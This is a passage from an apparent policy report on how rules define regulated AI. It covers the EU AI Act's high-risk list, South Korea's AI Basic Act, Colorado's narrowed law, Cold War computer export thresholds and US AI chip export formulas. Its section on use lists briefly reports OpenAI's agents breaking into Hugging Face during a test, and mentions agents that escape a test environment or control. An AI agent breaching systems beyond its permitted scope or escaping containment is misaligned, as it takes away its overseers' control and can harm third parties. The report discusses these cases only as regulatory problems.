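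Model B comes close to being a frontier model under the original RAISE Act. It was distilled from a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, and the act's distillation clause was written for such models. But the clause started at a training cost of $5 million, and Model B cost only about $4 million to train. A slightly larger training run would have made it a frontier model, but its developer would still have had no duties because it had spent far less than $100 million.

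Model A is among the best models in the world at finding software flaws, and its developer has revenue twenty times California's threshold. The state's law does not cover the model because its training used 40% less compute than the compute threshold. If the company has trained another model above 10^26 operations, it must publish a safety framework, but the framework does not have to mention Model A.

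## Lists of uses

Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The older half of the EU's AI Act classifies systems almost entirely by their use. The size of a training run and the developer's revenue don't matter under those rules, so a small program that scores loan applicants is high-risk, while a far more powerful model that only writes poems is not.

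### The EU's list

The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and lighter ones to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, build in human oversight and assess whether the system meets the rules before selling it.

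Article 6 makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs a third-party check before sale, such as software in a surgical robot. Or its intended use may be on the list in Annex III, which has eight areas in the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*:

| Area | Some of the listed uses | Left out |
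|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions | Confirming that someone is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure | |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting cheating in tests | |
| Employment | Filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring staff | |
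| Essential services | Welfare eligibility, credit scores, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls | Detecting financial fraud |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence, lie detectors | |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret facts and law, influencing how people vote | Tools that organise a campaign's logistics |

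Most entries cover systems "intended to be used" for a particular purpose. Under the Act, that purpose is the one stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a system's classification depends partly on how its provider describes it.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A system can be on the list and still escape the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It has to meet one of four conditions:

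- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting every CV into the same layout
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents that an official will then read

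The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate traits such as performance or reliability. Software that ranks job applicants by their likely performance therefore stays high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every application afterwards.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasoning before release, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. A company that wrongly exempts itself will probably go unnoticed until an authority asks or somebody complains. The amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the duty to register but reduced the information a provider must enter.

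### Job applicants and poems

Suppose a greeting-card firm uses a general chatbot to write birthday poems, and a recruitment agency uses the same chatbot, with the same weights, to rank 500 job applicants. Annex III of the AI Act lists the filtering of job applications but not the writing of poems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk.

Whether the chatbot company or the agency has the provider's duties depends on how the company described its product, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If all the company's documents clearly limited the chatbot to other tasks, the agency has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

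If the company instead presented the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. The chatbot is then high-risk even when someone uses it for a harmless task. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not change this if the sales material shows the chatbot comparing candidates.

This would narrow the exemption that the Council's 2022 text had offered providers, but would also put most general assistants in the high-risk category unless their makers rewrite their advertising. The guidelines are still a draft from May 2026 and will not bind the courts even when the Commission adopts them.

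Lawmakers added the separate rules for general-purpose models because of this difficulty with products that have no single purpose. They kept the list as well, so the same chatbot can fall under both.

### Changing the list, and when it applies

Under Article 7, the Commission can add or modify uses by delegated act, a measure that it writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission weighs factors such as how autonomously the system acts, whether people can opt out of its decisions and whether the harm is reversible. It can remove a use only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

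The Commission could therefore add a new way of monitoring workers, because employment is already an area on the list. Adding "designing organisms" or "searching for software flaws" would require a full legislative amendment, because each would be a new area. This makes the list easier to update when employers or police change how they use AI than when models create new kinds of danger.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was mainly due to unprepared national authorities and late technical standards. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated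 that month.

Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool built on a chatbot that its supplier replaces every few months may not benefit for long, depending largely on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

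The regulation also narrowed the product route. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery is now covered mostly by its own law.

### South Korea's two tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has both a use list and a compute threshold. In an analysis for IAPP, Eichen describes a two-step test for "high-impact" AI. The operator first checks whether the system is used in a listed domain, such as energy, healthcare, transport, hiring or lending, and then assesses whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights.

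The EU list covers marking at every level of education, while the Korean entry on student assessment covers only up to secondary school, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The Korean government can add whole areas to its list by presidential decree, but the European Commission cannot add whole areas to the EU's.

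Human review also counts for much more in Korea. According to the ministry's guidelines, a system generally isn't high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if that person merely approves whatever the software suggests. The ranking tool that the EU always treats as high-risk could therefore avoid the high-impact label in Korea if the recruiter actually reviews its rankings and makes the decision. An inspector would find that hard to establish, because a recruiter who agrees with the software 98% of the time may be careless or may have good software.

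The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) gives recruitment and loan screening as examples of high-impact services. However, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the Act took effect, the government said no domestic service fell into the category. The government expected that level 4 self-driving vehicles, which need no driver within set conditions, might qualify later. Shin & Kim's examples and the government's statement can both be true if a person still makes every hiring and lending decision, but then the category is empty because companies say that a person checks the system's output.

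The Act separately requires risk management and incident reporting for the most powerful models. These are models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or rights. In January the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. Grok 3 had already passed 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, so officials must have doubted the estimate or thought that the model failed one of the vaguer conditions.

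The Act also uses a size test, under which a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act therefore uses four of the five kinds of criterion, all except a capability test.

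The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government is generally not imposing fines for at least the first year. Industry was still questioning the criteria for high-impact AI six months after the Act began, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). In November a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee said it was unclear who had which duties, as reported by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The lawyer also said there were too few procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI acts by itself and causes an accident.

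### China, Japan and Britain

China's binding rules depend on whether the public can use a service. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The 2023 measures cover a modest public chatbot but not an enormous model that a laboratory trains and keeps for internal research. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a general article on AI that provides for better risk monitoring, but it adds no frontier category.

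Japan's 2025 act on AI research and use covers AI technology in general. It has no compute threshold, list of high-risk uses or fines, but the government can investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance. A precise definition is less necessary because a company loses little by being covered.

In July 2024, the British government promised legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models", using the language of the Bletchley summit. The promised bill has yet to add a threshold, so developers can't tell whether it would apply to one company or twenty.

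### Colorado narrows its definition

Colorado's 2024 AI act was the broadest American counterpart to Annex III. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, which could include a score that a loan officer glanced at and ignored.

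The legislature postponed that act and in 2026 rewrote it as SB 26-189, which narrows the definition. The Center for Data Innovation describes the new version as a law on automated decision-making technology and groups it with other rules that apply based on how people use a system.

Lawmakers can narrow a list of regulated uses without removing any, by raising how much influence software must have on a decision before the law applies. Europe's exemption for minor tasks and Korea's allowance for human review work the same way. Such changes attract less attention than removing "employment" from a list would, but they may exempt more systems. They also reward companies for putting a person at the end of the process, whether or not that person has time to disagree with the software.

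### Does the risk come from the use?

There is a good case for regulating uses. When the same model writes poems for one customer and screens job applicants for another, the weights are identical, so the difference in risk must come from what the customers do. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects suffers the same harm whether training it took 10^20 operations or 10^26. The organisation using the system also knows things the developer doesn't, such as who the applicants are and whether anyone checks the results. Lists of uses also stay relevant longer than compute thresholds. The 2021 proposal already listed recruitment, and that entry still makes sense, while the compute threshold chosen in 2023 has lost much of its meaning.

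But some harms arise when nobody has put the model to a listed use. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the damage happens before any use, and the thief will ignore the instructions for use. Only a duty on the developer to protect the weights can help, and it has to apply as soon as they are worth stealing. CSIS found such security measures in nearly all the frontier frameworks it compared.

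Misuse causes a similar problem. The AI Act classifies systems under Annex III by their intended purpose, and it defines foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. A provider must plan for misuse if its system is already high-risk, but the possibility that criminals will use a chatbot to attack a hospital doesn't put the chatbot on the list. An agent that acts by itself is even further from any listed use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, neither OpenAI nor any customer had chosen that purpose.

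Defenders of use lists can reply that lawmakers could add entries for these harms too. The EU did something close to this in 2026, when it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December, covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it if their providers haven't taken reasonable precautions, so the provider of a general image generator can't avoid the ban just by stating a different purpose.

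That wording works because the forbidden result is easy to recognise and a provider can test for it before release. A similar ban would be much harder to write for an agent that finds its own way out of a test environment. The wording also moves away from regulating use, since it depends on what a system can produce and how well its maker has restrained it. Lists of uses suit decisions about people, where the harm falls on an identifiable applicant or patient. For stolen weights and agents that escape control, rules have to apply to the model or its developer.

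### The four test models under Annex III

| Model | High-risk? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A: general agent, among the best at finding software flaws | Depends | How its developer describes the product |
| B: distilled copy from a firm of 40 people | Depends | The same |
| C: weather forecaster | Normally not | Whether someone makes it a safety component |
| D: biological sequences | No | Designing organisms is not a listed area |

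Under the draft guidelines, Model A would be high-risk if its developer sold it as an agent for any kind of work, but not if the developer clearly and consistently excluded hiring, lending and the other listed uses. Its skill at finding software flaws, which is the reason for worrying about it, would not affect this classification.

Model B is treated the same way regardless of its size. This is one of the few definitions under which a distilled copy has no advantage over its teacher. The 40-person firm would have simpler quality-management paperwork, but it would still have to meet the requirements if it offered the model for sorting job applicants.

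Model C could become high-risk if an electricity company built it into a system that shuts down power lines before a storm, because that system would be a safety component of critical infrastructure. The model might also meet all three of Korea's conditions, which, as Eichen describes them, don't require a model to be general-purpose. It used 2×10^26 operations, could be the best of its kind, and affects people's safety through storm warnings.

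Model D is outside Annex III however good it becomes at designing pathogens, and the Commission couldn't add it without new legislation. If a hospital used a system built on Model D to diagnose patients, the law on medical devices might make that system high-risk because of that use, regardless of the model's ability to design pathogens.

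## How export controls defined a powerful computer

Governments struggled to keep a technical definition current long before 2023. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from reaching the Soviet bloc. They were concerned about computers because computers can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. Until the mid-1980s, US companies needed approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country, so nobody had to define a powerful one.

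The personal computer made that unworkable, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government. Manufacturers around the world were selling millions of small machines through many dealers, and nobody could track them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department decontrolled the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Officials now had to separate the machines anybody could buy from the ones worth controlling.

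Export controls first defined powerful computers by listing specific models. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest computers, and added new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (Mflops). They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that decisions were arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with the threshold at 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. In June 1991 the two countries agreed on a threshold in a new unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A White House statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) defines supercomputers as computers above 195 MTOPS.

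### How to calculate MTOPS

The new measure, composite theoretical performance, was meant to rate every kind of computer on one scale, including machines that did little floating-point arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. Find the highest number of operations, in millions per second, that each processor could perform.
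2. Multiply it by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the length in bits of the numbers the processor works on. A 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two thirds.
3. Add the processors together, starting with the fastest, and discount all the others. If they share memory, each of the others counts for 75%. If they have separate memories, the discount grows with the number of processors, and slow connections between them can increase it further.

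For example, a server with 32 processors that share memory, each rated at 7,800 MTOPS, comes to 7,800 × (1 + 31 × 0.75), or about 189,000 MTOPS. The result is theoretical because the calculation leaves out how fast memory can supply data and whether a real program could keep all 32 processors busy.

### From 195 to 190,000

By early 1993 ordinary engineering workstations were reaching the limit of 195. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to raise it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

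In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. It let companies sell computers of any power to close allies and almost none to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Debate then centred on the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The later limits in this table apply to that tier and come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

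| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. Officials instead renegotiated the number each time, usually after pressure from industry.

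Some critics thought the industry was exaggerating. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* argued that the Commerce Department denied less than 2% of high-tech license applications. Japan, the only other serious producer, had controls as strict as America's, so American companies were losing few sales to foreign rivals.

### A gap between two bounds

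Goodman and colleagues tried to replace this bargaining with a method. They started from three premises: some important military problems need a powerful computer, some hostile countries have the skills to work on those problems, and sellers and governments can keep track of powerful computers. Without the first two, there is no reason for controls, and without the third, controls can't work.

The third premise gives a lower bound, which is the performance of the most powerful computer whose movements nobody can track. Computers are hard to track if they are small, sell in large numbers through dealers, or let the owner add processors without the manufacturer's help. In mid-1995 the best example was a multiprocessor workstation from Silicon Graphics, with several thousand in use. The study assumed that such machines become uncontrollable about two years after they first ship. If a hostile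 country can already build or buy a faster computer, that faster computer sets the lower bound instead. An export limit below the lower bound costs companies sales without preventing anyone from getting a computer that powerful.

To find the upper bound, analysts ask the people who do the military work to name the weakest computer that would still give them a useful answer. A machine that takes a month to break a code may be no help if the message matters only for a day. The computing power needed for a given problem usually falls as methods improve. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, so a hostile country could have bought enough computing power for the job under the 1994 limit.

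A workable limit has to lie between the two bounds. In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The first important group of military uses still out of reach began at about 7,000, and a second group began at about 10,000. Officials could set the limit near the lower bound to control everything that could be controlled, or near the upper bound to help exporters without giving up much. The study recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

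The 1996 limit for civilian buyers, 7,000, is at the top of the gap. The limit for military buyers, 2,000, is well below the bottom, at a level that was impossible to enforce, according to the study. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license, and it ended up at a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese army, the kind of buyer the lower limit was meant to stop. The United States got the computer back that November.

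The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, disputed the lower bound. *Export Controls*, GAO testimony based on a September 1998 report, found that American manufacturers had reported no lost sales to foreign competitors in third-tier countries, and that those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The law did not define "widely available" or "controllable". GAO asked whether another country would openly sell such a machine, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether anyone could stop a buyer from getting an American one through a dealer.

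### When the gap closed

The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,600 MTOPS in 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, examined the premises again. McLoughlin and Fergusson combine the military requirements from both studies. Set beside the projections and the limits, they show when each group of uses was lost:

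| Military use | Power needed (MTOPS) | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar sensor design, some radar processing | About 7,000 to 9,000 | Uncontrollable machines, from about 1997 |
| Basic simulation of nuclear blasts | From about 10,500 | Uncontrollable machines, before 2000 |
| Detailed weather forecasting, advanced aircraft design | 20,000 to 22,000 | The limit of August 2000 |
| Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons | 46,000 to 76,000 | The limit of January 2001 |
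| Processing signals from several towed sonar arrays | Over 120,000 | The limit of January 2002 |

For the first group, the gap closed about two years after the study appeared, but the limit for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 MTOPS until after July 1999. For roughly two years, the limit was therefore below the level that, according to the study, anyone could control. In 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, enough for work that had needed a supercomputer nine years earlier.

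In the last three rows, the government's own limit exceeded the military requirement, but it is unclear whether uncontrollable machines had also exceeded it. GAO thought that in 2002 they had not.

### The 1998 law and GAO's objections

Congress distrusted these increases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

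The wait mattered because computers were improving quickly. If the machines on sale doubled in power every thirteen months, as the limit did, a level that matched the market on the day of the president's report would be almost 30% too low six months later. In February 2000 the administration raised the notification level from 6,500 to 12,500, and the change took effect in August. License limits could change faster. GAO reported that the 28,000 limit set in August 2000 took effect immediately. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

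The act also made the controls hard to abolish. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending them because no meaningful measure existed, but the act required him to keep them. He recommended that the next administration seek repeal. The House rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

Each justification had to cover whether foreign suppliers sold computers between the old and new levels, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the justification for raising the level from 85,000 to 190,000 and found that it met none of these requirements adequately.

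The president's report predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw a lack of software and customers for it. The prediction came from the industry, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. In 2001 the department received only 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15.

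GAO calculated that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Many of those needs were probably below the old limit of 85,000 as well, so third-tier countries could already meet them. The case for keeping the old limit therefore depends on the share of needs between 85,000 and 190,000, and the president's report contained little information on it. Defense officials told GAO that the market, and what they believed they could control, had determined the new limit, and that a complete list of military uses might be impossible to compile.

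Commerce disagreed with GAO and said it had reviewed the market and consulted other agencies. The State Department conceded several shortcomings but thought they didn't change the conclusion, because countries could link smaller computers together. GAO's argument about the evidence is convincing, but the State Department's point about linking computers is a more serious challenge to the controls, because it would apply even if the threshold were fully justified.

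### Clusters

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that split the work of one large problem over a network. The MTOPS rules required exporters to add processors together only if they shared memory or were joined by specially designed hardware. If a buyer in 2004 had joined twenty desktops rated at 10,000 MTOPS each over an office network, their combined rating would have been 200,000, above the limit of 190,000, but the exporter would not have had to add them together.

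Adding up the computing power of a cluster's machines exaggerates what the cluster can do. Goodman and colleagues found that ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a purpose-built parallel computer, in both the volume of data they carried and the delay. A cluster does well when each machine can work alone for a long time, as in analysing thousands of separate images, but badly when the machines must constantly exchange results. Weather forecasting requires such exchanges because the air in one region affects the air in the next.

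Clusters could adequately perform about two thirds of the military research and development programs in the 1995 study. Governments could not control any part of most clusters, because the workstations were on open sale and the software to coordinate them was free on the internet. In the 2002 dispute, the State Department's position contradicted a Defense Department analysis, which had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. Both were right about some tasks. A buyer who wanted to process sonar signals aboard a ship still needed the controlled machine, but one who wanted to test thousands of design variations often didn't.

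MTOPS could not capture this difference because it rated one machine at a time and ignored the task. In 2000 and 2001, GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning it. They disagreed about what should replace it, and CSIS thought no single number would be adequate.

### Adjusted peak performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS on 24 April 2006, after the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed on the new measure. The bureau gave two main reasons for the change. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips performed in bulk for video and sound, so it overstated those chips' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a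 long row of numbers at once and mattered more to weapons laboratories.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate, the number of these operations it performs per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion adjusted operations per second.

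The bureau gives the example of a dual-core Itanium chip running at 4 billion cycles per second, which it rates at 0.0384 WT. This implies 32 operations per cycle, since 0.3 × 32 × 4×10^9 = 3.84×10^10. A computer needed 20 of these chips, or seven vector processors of the same speed, to exceed the new limit of 0.75 WT. The Cray-1, the yardstick in 1988, rates about 0.00014 WT on the same scale, so the new limit was equivalent to more than 5,000 Cray-1s.

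APP largely excluded clusters, because exporters do not add up processors connected only by a local network. The bureau explained that the 0.75 limit took into account the power of Chinese clusters, some of which were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It had also considered measuring memory speed or the connections between processors, which would have better reflected military users' needs, but rejected these measures because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

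GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress on the new formula's 0.75 WT limit again failed to meet the requirements of the 1998 act. The limit also soon needed raising, and by the early 2020s it was 70 WT, more than 90 times the original.

### Encryption keys

The United States also limited exports of encryption software by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s officials readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using idle workstations. The government then allowed 56 bits, or 65,536 times as many keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built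 a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government largely gave up limiting key length in retail products. Foreign companies were already selling stronger encryption, so the limit had mainly weakened American companies' products.

Compute thresholds for frontier AI go out of date in much the same way as these limits did.

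## How export controls defined an advanced AI chip and a controlled model

The formula that replaced MTOPS in 2006 counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which most scientific computing uses. Developers mostly train AI models using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The formula gives vector processors a higher weight, but the H100 still reaches only about 31 weighted teraflops, less than half the 70 at which the general limit on computers applied. The chip is 29 times as fast at 16 bits. Officials who wanted to restrict AI chips needed a new definition, and they published one in October 2022.

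### October 2022: speed and connections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered chips that met two conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if it had both:

- a processing performance of 4,800 or more, where performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers
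- a total transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, leaving out ordinary memory

A chip could reach 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Connection speed mattered because training a large model in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips, which split the work and constantly exchange results. Slow connections leave chips idle. BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial.

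In a briefing that month, BIS (2022) said the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible. The 1995 Stanford study of computer exports based its upper bound on specific military uses. A policy of keeping a lead has no such bound, because limiting a rival to slower chips always helps a little.

Nvidia redesigned its products within weeks. It sold Chinese customers the A800 in place of its A100, and in 2023 the H800 in place of the H100. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its connections to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Chips needed a license only if they exceeded the limits on both computing and connection speed, so the H800 didn't need one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

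### October 2023: total performance and density

A year after the first rule, BIS concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and defined chips by two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

TPP is total processing performance. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, and the formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations. If a chip handles numbers of several bit lengths, exporters use the highest result, and they add up all the processing units on the chip. The die area is the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits that use the three-dimensional transistors made in advanced factories. BIS rewrote the TPP formula partly because companies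 had complained that the 2022 wording allowed several ways of doing the calculation.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Strictest tier |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Strictest tier |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Lower tier |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Lower tier |

BIS reviewed license applications to export the strictest tier of data-center chips to China with a presumption of denial. Exporters could send lower-tier chips there after notifying the agency, which had 25 days to object. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers were exempt if their total processing performance was below 4,800, so a gaming chip's classification depended partly on how the company marketed it.

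The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would match the whole chip's and it would stay in the strictest tier.

According to Nvidia's specifications and industry analyses, the H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing that by its die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of 19.4.

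| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Connections to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Die area (square millimeters) | 814 | 814 | 814 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Covered by the 2022 rule? | Yes | No | No |
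| Covered by the 2023 rule? | Yes | Yes | No |

Officials told reporters that the density threshold, together with the existing performance threshold, caught the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But density mattered little for the H800. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the chip came under control as soon as BIS dropped the interconnect bandwidth criterion.

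The H20 was Nvidia's next product for China. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is just under 3.2. Nvidia used a die the size of the H100's, with most of the computing capacity unavailable. The unused part lowers the density because the whole die still counts toward the area.

BIS no longer tested connections between chips, so the H20 could have them at full speed, and neither formula included memory. Memory speed matters when people use a model because the chip has to read nearly all the weights for each word it generates. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. The H20 can read that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could generate text faster for a single user.

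The 2023 rule still made the main training run much harder, because the H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 is good at generating text, and reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which both require a lot of text generation, became much more important after 2023.

In the same month, BIS was loosening its older controls on ordinary computers. BIS (2023) expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year, so companies would soon exceed the existing limits without any new technology. The 1995 study used the same reasoning. Between the two chip rules, BIS raised one limit on technology for building computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, but it lowered the threshold for AI chips.

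### The H20 and H200: from formulas to deals

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials did this by letter, without changing the published definition. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion.

By July the government had told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the change to trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. The April letter had a technical basis, since it added the memory speed that the 2023 formulas had left out. But the H20 itself did not change between March and August, so the reasons for treating it differently were not all technical.

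On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China much faster chips, the H200 and the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

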